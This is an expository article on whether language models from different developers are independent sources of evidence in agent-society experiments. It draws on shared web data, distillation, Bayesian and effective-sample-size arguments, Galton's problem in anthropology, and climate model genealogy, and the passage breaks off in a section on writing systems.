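# Shared training data, distillation and the independence of language model families

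## What a finding repeated in several model families is meant to show

Language model families are independent to the degree that models from different developers can count as separate sources of evidence when they behave alike. The question of independence arises mostly in research on groups of AI agents. A team lets agents exchange messages, sees them settle on a common story or habit, and finds the same habit when it repeats the experiment with another company's model. The exchange of messages may have produced the habit both times. Or each model may already have had it, because the two learned from much of the same text and one may have learned from the other. Judging between these explanations requires knowing roughly how companies make their models.

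### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, describes how developers first gather text from across the internet and filter out harmful material and duplicates. During the next stage, pretraining, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when a prediction is wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model.

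A base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. The continuation starts with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, the rights of plant breeders and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

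This further training is called post-training. Developers show the model example answers, reward it on tasks with checkable results such as mathematics and code, and tune it towards the answers people like, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style. The tuning requires preference data, which consists of pairs or rankings of answers that teach a model which one to favour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare several answers to one question, developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people would choose, and the developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model.

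According to Lambert, a human judgement costs a dollar or more and one from a strong model costs less than a cent, so developers have good reason to let models do some of the judging. Lambert warns that this feedback may carry over the judge's biases. Models also write example answers. Training text written by a model is called synthetic data, and training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

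A model family is one developer's line of models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen. Two families defined this way can still share the same pretraining. Lambert mentions that Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2.5 model by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### Agent societies

An agent is a language model plus software, often called a harness or scaffolding, that lets it keep notes, use tools and act over many turns. An agent society is a set of agents that exchange messages over time. In many multi-agent systems, the designer assigns roles and evaluates how well the team performs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with open-ended settings, where researchers assign no roles and study what overall structure emerges from local exchanges. Some of these societies run on public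 platforms, such as Moltbook, where agents became known for a lobster religion, and others run in a laboratory.

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave each of fifty agents a fixed written persona and a memory that the agent fills in itself, and connected them through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The agents had no goal and could write to anyone or no one. The team ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, on a Qwen model, because a single run cannot show whether an outcome is regular or accidental. In all ten runs, the agents at first talked widely, then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. Some of the same pairs formed across runs more often than chance or the sociability of particular agents would explain.

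They also tried other developers' models. The finding that the same pairs return held up against the stricter of their two chance baselines only in the original set-up. In the original runs, the emotional tone of two agents' first exchange had predicted whether a lasting tie would follow. That link reappeared in a single world built on GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model, but not in ten worlds built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. A cross-family replication, which repeats an experiment with another developer's model, can therefore fail, and a failure shows that the result depended on the model.

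### The inference from repetition to interaction

A finding that does repeat across model families is harder to interpret. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) describes agents that remember nothing between turns and communicate only through a shared store of text that decays. Runs with different combinations of models reliably produced divisions of labour, invented worlds and myths. Jones and Hauert attribute this to the agents' situation, arguing that agents with so little context have to keep external records and so evolve a culture. Their statistical analysis found coherence over longer stretches than the decaying store should have allowed, which is decent evidence that the agents kept rewriting and passing on their themes. It doesn't show where the myths came from, since every model had already been trained on a great many myths.

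When agents built on two different model families develop the same cultural item (a name, story, belief, norm or phrase that recurs in what they write), the finding is meant to show that the experimental situation, and in particular the interaction, produced it. This inference depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that the two families have nothing else relevant in common. If they do, the conclusion no longer follows.

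### The peer-pressure study

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) is a useful example because it is open about both the replication and the problem with it. The study tested how much disagreement it takes to make a model change its answer. The main experiment used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 45 yes-or-no questions, which combined three topics (green energy, responsible AI, mandatory vaccination), three ways of framing the issue, and five kinds of commitment, from values to intentions. Each prompt told the model what it had supposedly answered before and what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite, then asked for a final answer. The percentage varied from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and the team ran every combination thirty times.

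The model's tendency to switch its answer followed an S-shaped curve. It rarely switched when few peers disagreed, but the rate rose sharply around a turning point until it switched almost every time. On questions about attitudes, such as whether one feels positive about green energy, it switched from yes to no once about 63% of peers disagreed, but from no to yes only at about 93%. On questions about values, it switched from yes to no at about 85% and from no to yes at about 63%. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call this difference between directions a persuasion asymmetry.

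They then repeated five of the 45 questions, those on green energy in the economic framing, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It gave way at roughly 40 to 50% disagreement, compared with more than 70% for Gemini, but showed the same asymmetry, with attitudes hard to turn positive and values hard to turn negative. They conclude that the dynamics are "not an artifact of a single model", but add that generalising across models requires caution.

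To justify relying on a single main model, the paper cites research according to which the leading models are converging in their outputs, because developers use overlapping training data, similar alignment procedures (the post-training that shapes a model's conduct) and one another's synthetic text. That is a fair reason to think one model may represent many, but it is also a reason to expect GPT-4o-mini to repeat Gemini's behaviour because of common training. The stronger the argument for using one model, the less the second model adds as a check, though working out how much less requires a probability calculation. The second model can still add evidence, because the gap in thresholds shows that the two differ on at least one measure, so the asymmetry was not certain to appear in both.

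The repeated finding cannot support a claim about interaction, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert are more careful about this than their title might suggest. The ten peers were only percentages in a prompt, which one model answered by itself. The asymmetry must therefore come from the model and the wording of the prompt, and they suggest that the model picked up a mixture of human biases from its training data. They say they do not know whether training data, architecture or fine-tuning is responsible for the different thresholds.

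The study also included a simulation in which agents affected one another. One hundred agents were placed in networks of ten different shapes, and most agents read summaries of the actual opinions of nineteen neighbours. When 80% of the agents began with no, every run ended in unanimity. When 80% began with yes, three of the networks never reached unanimity, while a simple lattice always did. The shape of the network affected the outcome, so interaction clearly played some part in it. The repeat on GPT-4o-mini did not include this simulation.

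### Inherited and interactional content

Inherited content is what a model already tends to produce because of its training, before it interacts with any other agent. Suppose twenty agents in a simulated village, all running on the same model, start holding a lantern festival after the harvest. If that model usually proposes lanterns when asked on its own to invent a village festival, the festival is inherited, even if the agents exchanged many messages while planning it.

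Interactional content arises when agents exchange messages, and no agent would have produced it alone. Suppose one villager misspells "ledger" as "Ledgar" in a note, a second takes it for a place name, and a week later the whole village arranges to meet at Ledgar. Nothing would lead a model asked about the village on its own to produce that word, and another run of the same village would probably end with a different word or none.

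Real cases can mix inheritance and interaction. For example, agents may talk and settle on one of several festivals that their model would have proposed anyway, so that the list is inherited but the choice comes partly from the interaction. In an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, groups of agents built on Meta's Llama models and groups built on Anthropic's Claude all came to agree on arbitrary names. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that all the models may have read about such games, in which case they are mirroring their training data. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, accept that contamination is an important methodological challenge but hold that it does not explain their main results.

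### How two developers' models come to carry the same content

Common web text is the broadest route by which model families come to share phrases and beliefs. Developers who gather examples from across the internet draw on the same encyclopedias, forums and news sites, so a phrase or belief that is frequent there will reach all of their models, even if no developer copies from another.

The shared training text includes fiction, which agent experiments tend to draw out. A prompt that places several AIs in a closed world and leaves them to themselves sets up a situation that science fiction writers have written about for generations. Models trained on those stories can be expected to produce similar ones, with secret languages, awakenings and new religions. If two families do this, the shared stories may explain both results.

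A third source of dependence between families, which different brand names do not reveal, is the influence of one model on another. According to Lambert, developers of open models (those whose weights anyone can download) commonly distil training data from closed commercial ones, sometimes against the wishes of the company that owns the closed model. A model can also influence another by grading its outputs during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, took its prompts for one stage from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset published by Anthropic, and got every reward in that stage from a Skywork reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. That stage did not train on Anthropic's preference labels, so the influence came from Anthropic's choice of prompts and the Qwen-based model's scoring.

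The last route does not depend on training. Researchers usually give every agent the same prompt and harness, and keep both when they change the model, so the shared setup can itself produce agreement. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran agents on twelve open models and had pairs of agents pick a name from a list of ten. With six of the models, the group reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which his rule could detect it. For the five whose records he had kept, every one of the first twenty interactions was a match on the first name in the list. All agents had seen the list in the same order. When he gave each agent its own shuffled copy, the five models still converged, but needed 75 to 129 interactions. They still settled on the same name, so part of the agreement came from a shared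 leaning towards the label and part from its position.

Repeating the original version across all twelve models would have shown Bin Tareaf how widespread the fast agreement was, but not why the agents agreed, because every repeat would have included the same list. In general, a cross-family replication tests whether a result holds beyond one model. To find the cause, an experimenter has to remove a suspected cause and keep the rest, for instance by shuffling the list or by giving the same prompt to one agent alone as a baseline. Neither step removes the influence of the models' training data. For that reason, Barrie and Törnberg regard the contamination problem as intractable for simulations of this kind unless researchers strictly control the training data, which users of commercial models cannot do.

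## How much related sources add to one another

How general a cultural item is among models is a separate question from whether interaction between agents caused it. An item that only one family's agents produce may still come from their interaction. Replication mainly helps show how general an item is, and a small calculation shows how little it helps establish the cause.

### A worked example

Suppose that agents built on one family's model have started holding a lantern festival, and that three explanations look equally likely before any further experiment. The festival may be a quirk of one developer's training, in which case the probability that agents from another family would show it might be 0.05. All families may have inherited it from shared sources, in which case that probability would be 0.8. Or agents in each family may develop it independently by interacting with one another,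 in which case it would also be 0.8. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Now a second family also shows the festival. By Bayes' rule, each explanation's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability of this result if that explanation is true. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel, leaving 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8. Dividing by their sum, 1.65, gives about 0.03 for the quirk and 0.485 each for inheritance and interaction. If a third family also shows it, the quirk falls to about 0.002 and the other two rise to 0.499 each.

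The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The ratio for inheritance over the quirk is 16, so each replication multiplies those odds by 16, and the quirk soon becomes very unlikely compared with inheritance. The ratio for inheritance over interaction is 1, so even replications in a hundred more families would not change those odds.

The result assumes that replication has the same 0.8 probability under inheritance and interaction, which is too high under interaction for many cultural items. If a custom grows out of accidents in a conversation, like the misspelt "Ledgar" that became a meeting place, a second family's agents should arrive at a different custom. If the probability under interaction is 0.1 instead, a single successful replication makes the probability of inheritance 0.84 and that of interaction 0.11. Finding the same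 specific name or story in two families is then evidence against interaction. The equal 0.8 is better suited to results about group structure, such as the lasting pairs that Alisch and colleagues found, or to cases where the agents' situation pushes any group towards the same solution, as Jones and Hauert argue for agents with no memory.

The calculation also assumes that the third family is independent of the other two. If its developer trained it partly on the first family's output, a quirk of the first family could pass to the third, and the probability of seeing it there might be 0.6 instead of 0.05. Testing the third family would then lower the probability that the finding is a quirk only from 0.030 to 0.023. Replication is normally good at ruling out a peculiarity of one developer, but it is weaker even at that when the families are related.

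To distinguish inheritance from interaction, a researcher needs an observation that the two predict differently. One candidate is a solo baseline, in which one agent gets the same prompt alone. If the festival is inherited, the agent might propose it with probability 0.7 rather than 1, because a trained habit can need a longer exchange to appear. If interaction produces it, the probability might be 0.05. The likelihood ratio is then 14, so a baseline that shows the festival raises the probability of inheritance from 0.5 to about 0.93. A baseline without the festival is weaker evidence, favouring interaction by 0.95 to 0.3, or about 3 to 1, since one prompt may fail to bring out an inherited habit. Either result is better evidence about the cause than any number of replications on families that share the same sources. Some experiments on the naming game include baselines of this kind.

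A replication could distinguish inheritance from interaction if the item were absent from the new family's training. The festival would then have a low probability under inheritance, perhaps 0.05, but still 0.8 under interaction. How much an ordinary replication reveals about cause therefore depends on how much training the families share.

### The effective number of replications

Statisticians have a formula for the value of related sources. Applied to *n* model families, it assumes that each family supplies one measurement, such as the share of runs in which its agents start a festival. The goal is to estimate the rate among models in general. Each measurement deviates from that rate with the same variance σ², and any two deviations have the same correlation ρ, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when one is a copy of the other.

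The variance of the average of the *n* measurements adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divides the total by *n*²:

Var(mean) = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = (σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The average of *m* fully independent measurements would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of replications:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

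When ρ is 0 the formula gives *n*, and when ρ is 1 it gives 1, however many families there are. Dividing the numerator and denominator by *n* gives 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). The term (1 − ρ)/*n* shrinks towards zero as families are added but never becomes negative, so the effective number can approach 1/ρ but never exceed it.

| Correlation ρ | 2 families | 5 families | 20 families | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
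|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, twenty families provide slightly less evidence than two unrelated ones. A team with money for one more replication would learn more from a distantly related family than from another closely related one.

The formula assumes equal variances, the same correlation for every pair, and equal weights in the average. If the correlations differ, their mean can stand in for ρ, but a plain average may then be a poor way to combine the sources. With five copies of one model and a sixth, unrelated model, ten of the fifteen pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other five have 0, so the mean is two thirds and the effective number is about 1.4. Counting the five copies as one source would raise the effective number to 2, which is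 the actual number of independent sources.

The correlation must also be the one for the quantity under study. Several teams have measured how often language models make the same mistakes on tests, but those figures may not hold for the stories that models tell. Even with the right correlation, the effective number only describes how precisely we can estimate, from a set of families, how common an item is. Assessing why the item is common requires likelihood ratios.

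### Galton's objection to Tylor

Anthropologists faced the problem of related sources in the nineteenth century. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples to find which customs went together. More than thirty peoples named a parent after the child, as when the Bechuana called the missionary Moffat "father of Mary". Husbands avoided their wives' relatives in 53 of the 350. If the two customs were unrelated, they should have coincided in about 30 × 53/350 peoples, or between four and five. Tylor put the chance figure at four and counted fourteen. Naming the parent after the child also coincided with the husband living among his wife's family 22 times, against eleven expected by chance.

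Tylor hoped to infer "causes acting over the whole range of mankind" from such recurrences. The argument from replication across model families has the same form, with model families in place of peoples. Galton raised the objection that now bears his name in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, which the same journal printed in 1889. He objected that peoples may share a custom because they descend from one people or because one borrowed it from another. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) repeats Galton's phrase for customs with a common source, "duplicate copies" of an original.

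To see how much the objection could matter, suppose kinship had left Tylor's 350 peoples in groups of five with identical customs. There would then be only 70 independent peoples, with about three coincidences instead of fourteen, and less than one expected by chance instead of four. The ratio of observed to expected would still be 3.5, so the association would look as strong as before, but there would be much less reason to trust it. Fourteen coincidences when four are expected is about five standard deviations above chance, while about three when less than one is expected is only a little over two.

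Anthropologists first tried to solve the problem through sampling. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample contains 186 societies selected to avoid close relatives. Bromham and colleagues do not think this is enough, because the societies in the sample still most resemble their nearer relatives. Among the Pacific societies, they expect the Maori and the Marquesans to be more alike in most respects than either is to the Balinese. They also cite analyses in which about half of the sample's variables cluster by descent or location. An experimenter who picks one model from each of five companies is using much the same method, and a difference in company is weaker evidence of separate origins than an ocean between two societies.

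Phylogenetic comparative methods, which biologists developed for species, account for shared ancestry statistically. To compare societies, a researcher starts with a phylogeny, a tree showing which societies descend from which, usually based on their languages. She uses it to build a matrix of how similar each pair should be because of common ancestry. A regression that includes this matrix discounts what close relatives have in common. In effect, it gives every pair its own ρ, and it would treat five near-copies and one unrelated source as roughly two sources.

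The tree also lets researchers count separate events. *Identifying post-marital residence patterns in prehistory*, a study of whether house size reveals where couples lived after marriage, uses a phylogeny to detect changes in house size that arose independently when residence rules changed. Three such changes in separate branches are stronger evidence that residence rules affect house size than ten related societies with large houses, which may reflect one change in a common ancestor. Where there is no full tree, Bromham and colleagues describe a simpler option, comparing pairs of cultures that are closer to each other than to any other culture in the study.

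In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection but neighbouring or related nations resembled one another. A sound test should report a false association in about 5% of simulations. Ordinary regression did so in up to 77% when neighbours strongly resembled one another, and in up to 36% when nations related by descent did. Controlling for continent still left a false positive rate of 35% in the strongest case of resemblance between neighbours. Controlling for language family left 32% when the resemblance came from descent, because relatives within a family still resemble one another to different degrees. The false positives from descent disappeared only in a model that let nations covary according to how closely related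 their languages are.

Claessens and colleagues then reanalysed twelve published correlations between national characteristics, and six became compatible with no association once they included these controls. They tested only the first and simplest version of each analysis, so they do not claim to have refuted the studies. Bromham and colleagues were more critical of the theory that parasites shape human culture. Using data on fifty states, they found that the reported links between parasites and authoritarianism, democracy, sexual attitudes and language diversity were weak or absent after they accounted for kinship and distance. Kinship did not explain everything in either study, so one has to measure its effect case by case.

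### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists have a problem closer to that of language models, because people build climate models and reuse parts of one in another. Scientists run many of these models to see which projections agree. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations from whatever models research centres have the means to contribute. Nobody designed its collections as samples of independent estimates.

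Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, used a clustering method to group climate models by the similarity of their output. They compared how surface temperature or rainfall varied over space and time in control simulations, which run without changes in outside influences such as greenhouse gases. Models from the same institution came out close together, as did models that shared versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. The clustering recovered much of the models' known family history from their output alone.

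Two years later, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) examined the next generation of climate models. The new models agreed better with observations than the older ones, and the poorest had disappeared. But most were strongly tied to their predecessors, and some shared ideas and code with other models, so the study concluded that they were not independent of one another or of the previous generation. A field's models can therefore improve while its number of independent sources hardly grows.

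*The Discovery of Global Warming* (2010), an online history from the American Institute of Physics, includes a family tree by the historian Paul Edwards of atmospheric models through the 1980s. It now also refers to a genealogy by Kuma and colleagues (2023), who traced the atmospheric physics code of 167 models and identified twelve families. If the models in each family were copies and the families were unrelated, the 167 models would provide as much independent evidence as twelve. The effective number for any given projection could be higher, because models within a family differ, or lower, because developers of separate families read the same literature.

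*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews attempts to measure how much climate models depend on one another. The first difficulty is defining independence. In probability theory, two events are independent if learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. Good climate models should not be independent in this sense, because they should all resemble the real climate. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore want independence only where observations are too sparse to determine how a model should represent a process. Elsewhere, agreement may mean that the models are right.

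Some researchers try to measure how dependent models are on one another from their shared origins. Boé (2018), whose work the review describes, counted how many components, such as the atmosphere or the sea ice, pairs of climate models shared. The study treated two versions of a component as the same unless their major version numbers differed. Sharing even one component made two models' results measurably closer, and no component mattered more than the others. Abramowitz and colleagues find the approach attractive but laborious. Modelling centres number their versions differently, much source code is not freely available, and even a full history of the models' development would not show a user how to weight them.

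Other researchers measure the distance between models' outputs. This can mislead, since two models may reach similar results by different mechanisms and look related when they are not. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of two models whose outputs are close together. If the observations are far from both, the models look related and seem to share an error, but if the observations lie between them, both models may simply be good. The distance between the models cannot distinguish these cases, so several methods also consider how close each model comes to the observations.

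Another approach compares models' errors, meaning their departures from observation. If the errors are unrelated, averaging *n* models divides the error variance by *n* (the formula above with ρ = 0), and the average should approach the truth as models are added. Knutti and colleagues (2010) found that the average of an earlier generation of CMIP models did not appear to converge on the observations in this way.

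Part of the explanation is that the observations themselves vary by chance, since the climate is chaotic and there is only one Earth to observe. Suppose that each model and the observed record are independent draws from the same range of possible climates, each with variance σ². A model's error is the difference between its draw and the observed one, so it has variance 2σ². The errors of any two models share the observed draw, which gives them a covariance of σ² and a correlation of 0.5, even though the models are independent. Two papers in the review propose 0.5 as the benchmark for independence. Researchers who compare the errors of language models need to check the reference answers for a similar effect, because random faults in a shared answer key would also make unrelated models look alike.

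Climate scientists either give related models less weight or select a subset. Abramowitz and colleagues urge caution with both, since the result can change with the variable, region, period and observations a researcher chooses. They recommend testing any scheme on data not used to set it up. One way is to treat one model as if it were the real climate, tune the scheme on that model's past, and check whether it improves the prediction of that model's future. Because models share biases, they resemble one another more than they resemble the Earth, so a scheme may pass this test and still fail on the real climate. Ignoring dependence can also give poor results. Herger and colleagues (2018) found that subsets chosen only for how well each model performed could give a worse average than subsets chosen at random.

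### Robustness and independence in philosophy

Philosophers of science discuss the same inference as robustness, the agreement of several models or methods on one result. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if models with different simplifying assumptions lead to the same result, the result does not depend on any one of the simplifications. William Wimsatt (1981) generalised the idea into a standard for what to trust, which requires the routes to a result to be independent. He called the failure of that condition pseudo-robustness. His example was the mathematical models of group selection, the evolution of traits through the success of whole groups. Most of these models found group selection to be weak, but they shared assumptions that worked against it.

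Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) asked why agreement among simplified models should count as evidence. If one of the models is known to be true, then a result that follows from all of them is true. But simplified models are all false in some respect, and their agreement may only reflect something they have in common. Orzack and Sober also doubted that anyone had made clear what it means for models to be independent. Levins replied that the models in a good comparison share a plausible core and vary in the doubtful parts. Their agreement then shows that the result follows from the core, and the evidence for the core comes from elsewhere.

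Levins's answer helps with replications across model families, up to a point. These replications vary the language model and keep the prompts and the exchange of messages fixed, so agreement shows that the result does not depend on one developer's choices. Replication rules out the quirk in the festival example in the same way, and Orzack and Sober's doubts are not a reason to discard this evidence. But the shared training text also stays fixed. It is part of the core along with the interaction, so agreement cannot show which of the two is responsible for the result.

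### Where language models differ

Anthropologists and climate scientists have tools that do not transfer easily to language models. A phylogeny works best when most traits pass from parent to offspring. Evans, Greenhill and colleagues (2021), in *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution*, describe simulations in which methods for building language trees still recovered roughly the right tree when languages borrowed about 15% of their traits every thousand years. Researchers disagree about whether the methods that use such trees to study other customs can cope with borrowing. Nunn and colleagues hold that these methods should be used only when inheritance from parent to offspring is almost certain, while Currie and colleagues reply that Nunn's simulations had unrealistically high rates of borrowing.

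High rates of borrowing are realistic for language models. A new model may draw on several other developers' models at once, so a network describes its influences better than a tree. *Population Size and the Rate of Language Evolution* mentions networks as a way to represent languages that borrow from one another. But an accurate network requires good records. Kuma and colleagues could work from published descriptions of climate models, whereas companies seldom publish the full training data of their leading language models.

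There are also too few model families to estimate much. Tylor had some 350 peoples, while a study of agents may have models from only three or four developers, which is hardly enough to estimate even one correlation. Climate scientists can compare a model's output with the weather that occurred, and so distinguish agreement on the truth from agreement on a shared mistake. Researchers studying agents can measure how often two families favour the same myth, but they cannot make that distinction, because there is no correct answer to what religion a group of agents should found.

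Researchers can rerun a language model, which they cannot do with a society. Nobody could show Tylor what the Bechuana would have done without neighbours, but an experimenter can run the same model with and without other agents. This resembles comparing the pairs of closely related cultures that Bromham and colleagues describe, except that the two versions of the model share their whole training history. A difference between them cannot come from that history alone, so it has to involve whatever the experimenter changed, provided that the solo version received the same instructions and as many turns to write.

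## Common Crawl and the web text that most models share

Many language models are trained on text from Common Crawl, a small American non-profit organisation that has copied billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. How much this shared source reduces two models' independence depends on which pages each developer keeps and whether different pages carry the same stories.

### From a web archive to training text

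Baack (2024) studied Common Crawl for the Mozilla Foundation in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. The organisation had three employees at the time and an archive of more than 9.5 petabytes. It aimed to give researchers and small businesses the kind of data that only companies like Google had. Its crawler favours sites that many other sites link to, so the archive covers a small and uneven part of the web and leans heavily towards English. The staff deliberately leave in hate speech because some researchers want to study it. Developers therefore filter the archive before they train on it.

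*OLMo* (2024), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists the usual steps. Developers filter by language, quality and content, remove duplicates, mix the result with other sources, and split the text into tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Ai2's later report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the number of documents left at each stage. The team took 104 of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots, ending in December 2024. It dropped spam and adult sites, non-English text, and texts that were very short, very long or full of symbols. Then it removed exact copies, near copies (such as one article under two different page headers) and long passages repeated across pages.

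| Stage | Web documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Snapshots as collected | 252.6 |
| After language and rule-based filters | 38.8 |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removing near copies | 9.8 |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 |

To choose among the 9.7 billion pages, Ai2 trained a classifier to grade them. The examples of good text were ELI5, a set of plain explanations written by people, and three collections of chatbot exchanges made up largely of answers from OpenAI's models. The examples of poor text came from ordinary web pages. Pages that resembled ChatGPT's answers were therefore more likely to be chosen, so OpenAI's style affected the text Ai2 used for pretraining.

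To set the mixing weights, Ai2 trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and sources, tested them, fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted results. Code made up about 1.5% of the available text but 6.9% of the chosen mixture. The final set has 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl pages and only 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. *Dolma* (2024), the corpus for Ai2's first open model, had three trillion tokens, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on about 300 billion.

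Some filters are cruder than a classifier. One of *Dolma*'s rules deletes any web document in which more than half of the lines end without a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. This rule would delete most poems but not a short story in ordinary paragraphs. *Dolma* acknowledges in a footnote that "quality filter" is a poor name for such rules.

### Which developers report using it

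Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 of them (64%) had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. It supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3. If we pick two of the 47 models at random, the chance that both used Common Crawl is at least 40%. Most developers used a filtered version that someone else had published, such as Google's C4 or the one in EleutherAI's Pile. Baack could not tell what data GPT-4 and Llama 2 were trained on, because OpenAI and Meta did not disclose it.

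That count is now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated it for current models. *Common Corpus* (2025), which presents a rival collection of training text, goes further than Baack's figures and claims that nearly all language models to date share the pipeline GPT-3 introduced, which includes large-scale processing of Common Crawl. The developers who document their data fully are mostly small or publicly minded. *Olmo 3* classes Ai2's own models, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as fully open, but Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama only as open-weight.

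Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI's description of the data for GPT-5 and Google's for Gemini 3 fell far short of the detail that the template requires.

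Disclosure has improved since. Maynard, who tracks the filings on a personal blog, counted eleven models from seven providers on the standard form, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gives a higher total and mentions pages by Anthropic and Mistral that the lab found by accident. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash among the models whose summaries it could not find. Even a complete set of summaries would not show how much training data two models share, because the form reports quantities of data in a few broad size bands.

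### Where the overlap ends

Companies also train on text that their rivals lack. According to Maynard, the developers who had not filed the form typically describe a proprietary mixture of public information, licensed data and data generated by their own teams. When a publisher licenses its articles to one company, that company can train on text that others may never get. Facebook blocks Common Crawl from most or all of its pages, so a developer who relies on the archive gets little of what people write there, whereas Meta, which owns the site, holds all of it. Developers who use Common Crawl may also have different text depending on the date of their copy. The New York Times has pressed Common Crawl to remove its articles, so an older copy contains journalism that a newer one may not.

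Language is a larger difference. Ai2 kept only English pages, while the Polish group SpeakLeash builds its Bielik models for Polish, and Chinese developers have reason to use more Chinese text. Two models with different main languages should share less folklore than two English ones, though Common Crawl's lean towards English reduces this difference.

Different filters also make corpora less alike, but by less than one might expect, because developers reuse one another's filters. Where it could, Ai2 used text that another open project, DCLM, had already extracted from Common Crawl. Ai2 also followed DCLM's filtering rules with minor changes. To detect near-duplicate academic papers, it borrowed a setting from FineWeb, another open corpus made from Common Crawl. Ai2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, derives from one of OpenAI's. The climate models in Boé's study were in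 a similar position, and sharing one component was enough to bring two models' results measurably closer.

### Different pages with the same stories

Two corpora can cover the same subjects without sharing a page. If one web page in 100,000 describes a lantern festival, the 3.15 billion web documents in Ai2's final mix include about 31,500 such pages. If those documents were split evenly and at random between two developers, each would get about 15,750 of the pages, with a standard deviation of about 89, or just over half a percent. Overlap between the two corpora would be zero by the usual measure, yet the two models would train on lantern festivals about equally often.

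In practice, developers weight topics differently rather than splitting the web at random. If one developer gives lantern festivals half the weight that another does, its model will still train on thousands of texts about them. To remove a familiar story, a developer would have to filter out that story specifically.

Deduplication does little about this. Ai2's last step removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, about eighty English words. That reduces a thousand copies of one retelling of a myth to a single copy, but keeps every retelling written in different words. Measures of shared documents can therefore understate how similar two models' stories will be. For cultural items, how often a story appears matters more than which pages it appears on.

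### Four model families and the world's writing systems

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, tried to infer what text models were trained on from what the models have in common. He had compiled a database of 300 writing systems, and he asked four models ten yes-or-no questions about each system, such as whether people write it from right to left or use it for religion. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their answers matched the database on 74.5 to 81.5% of the 3,000 questions.

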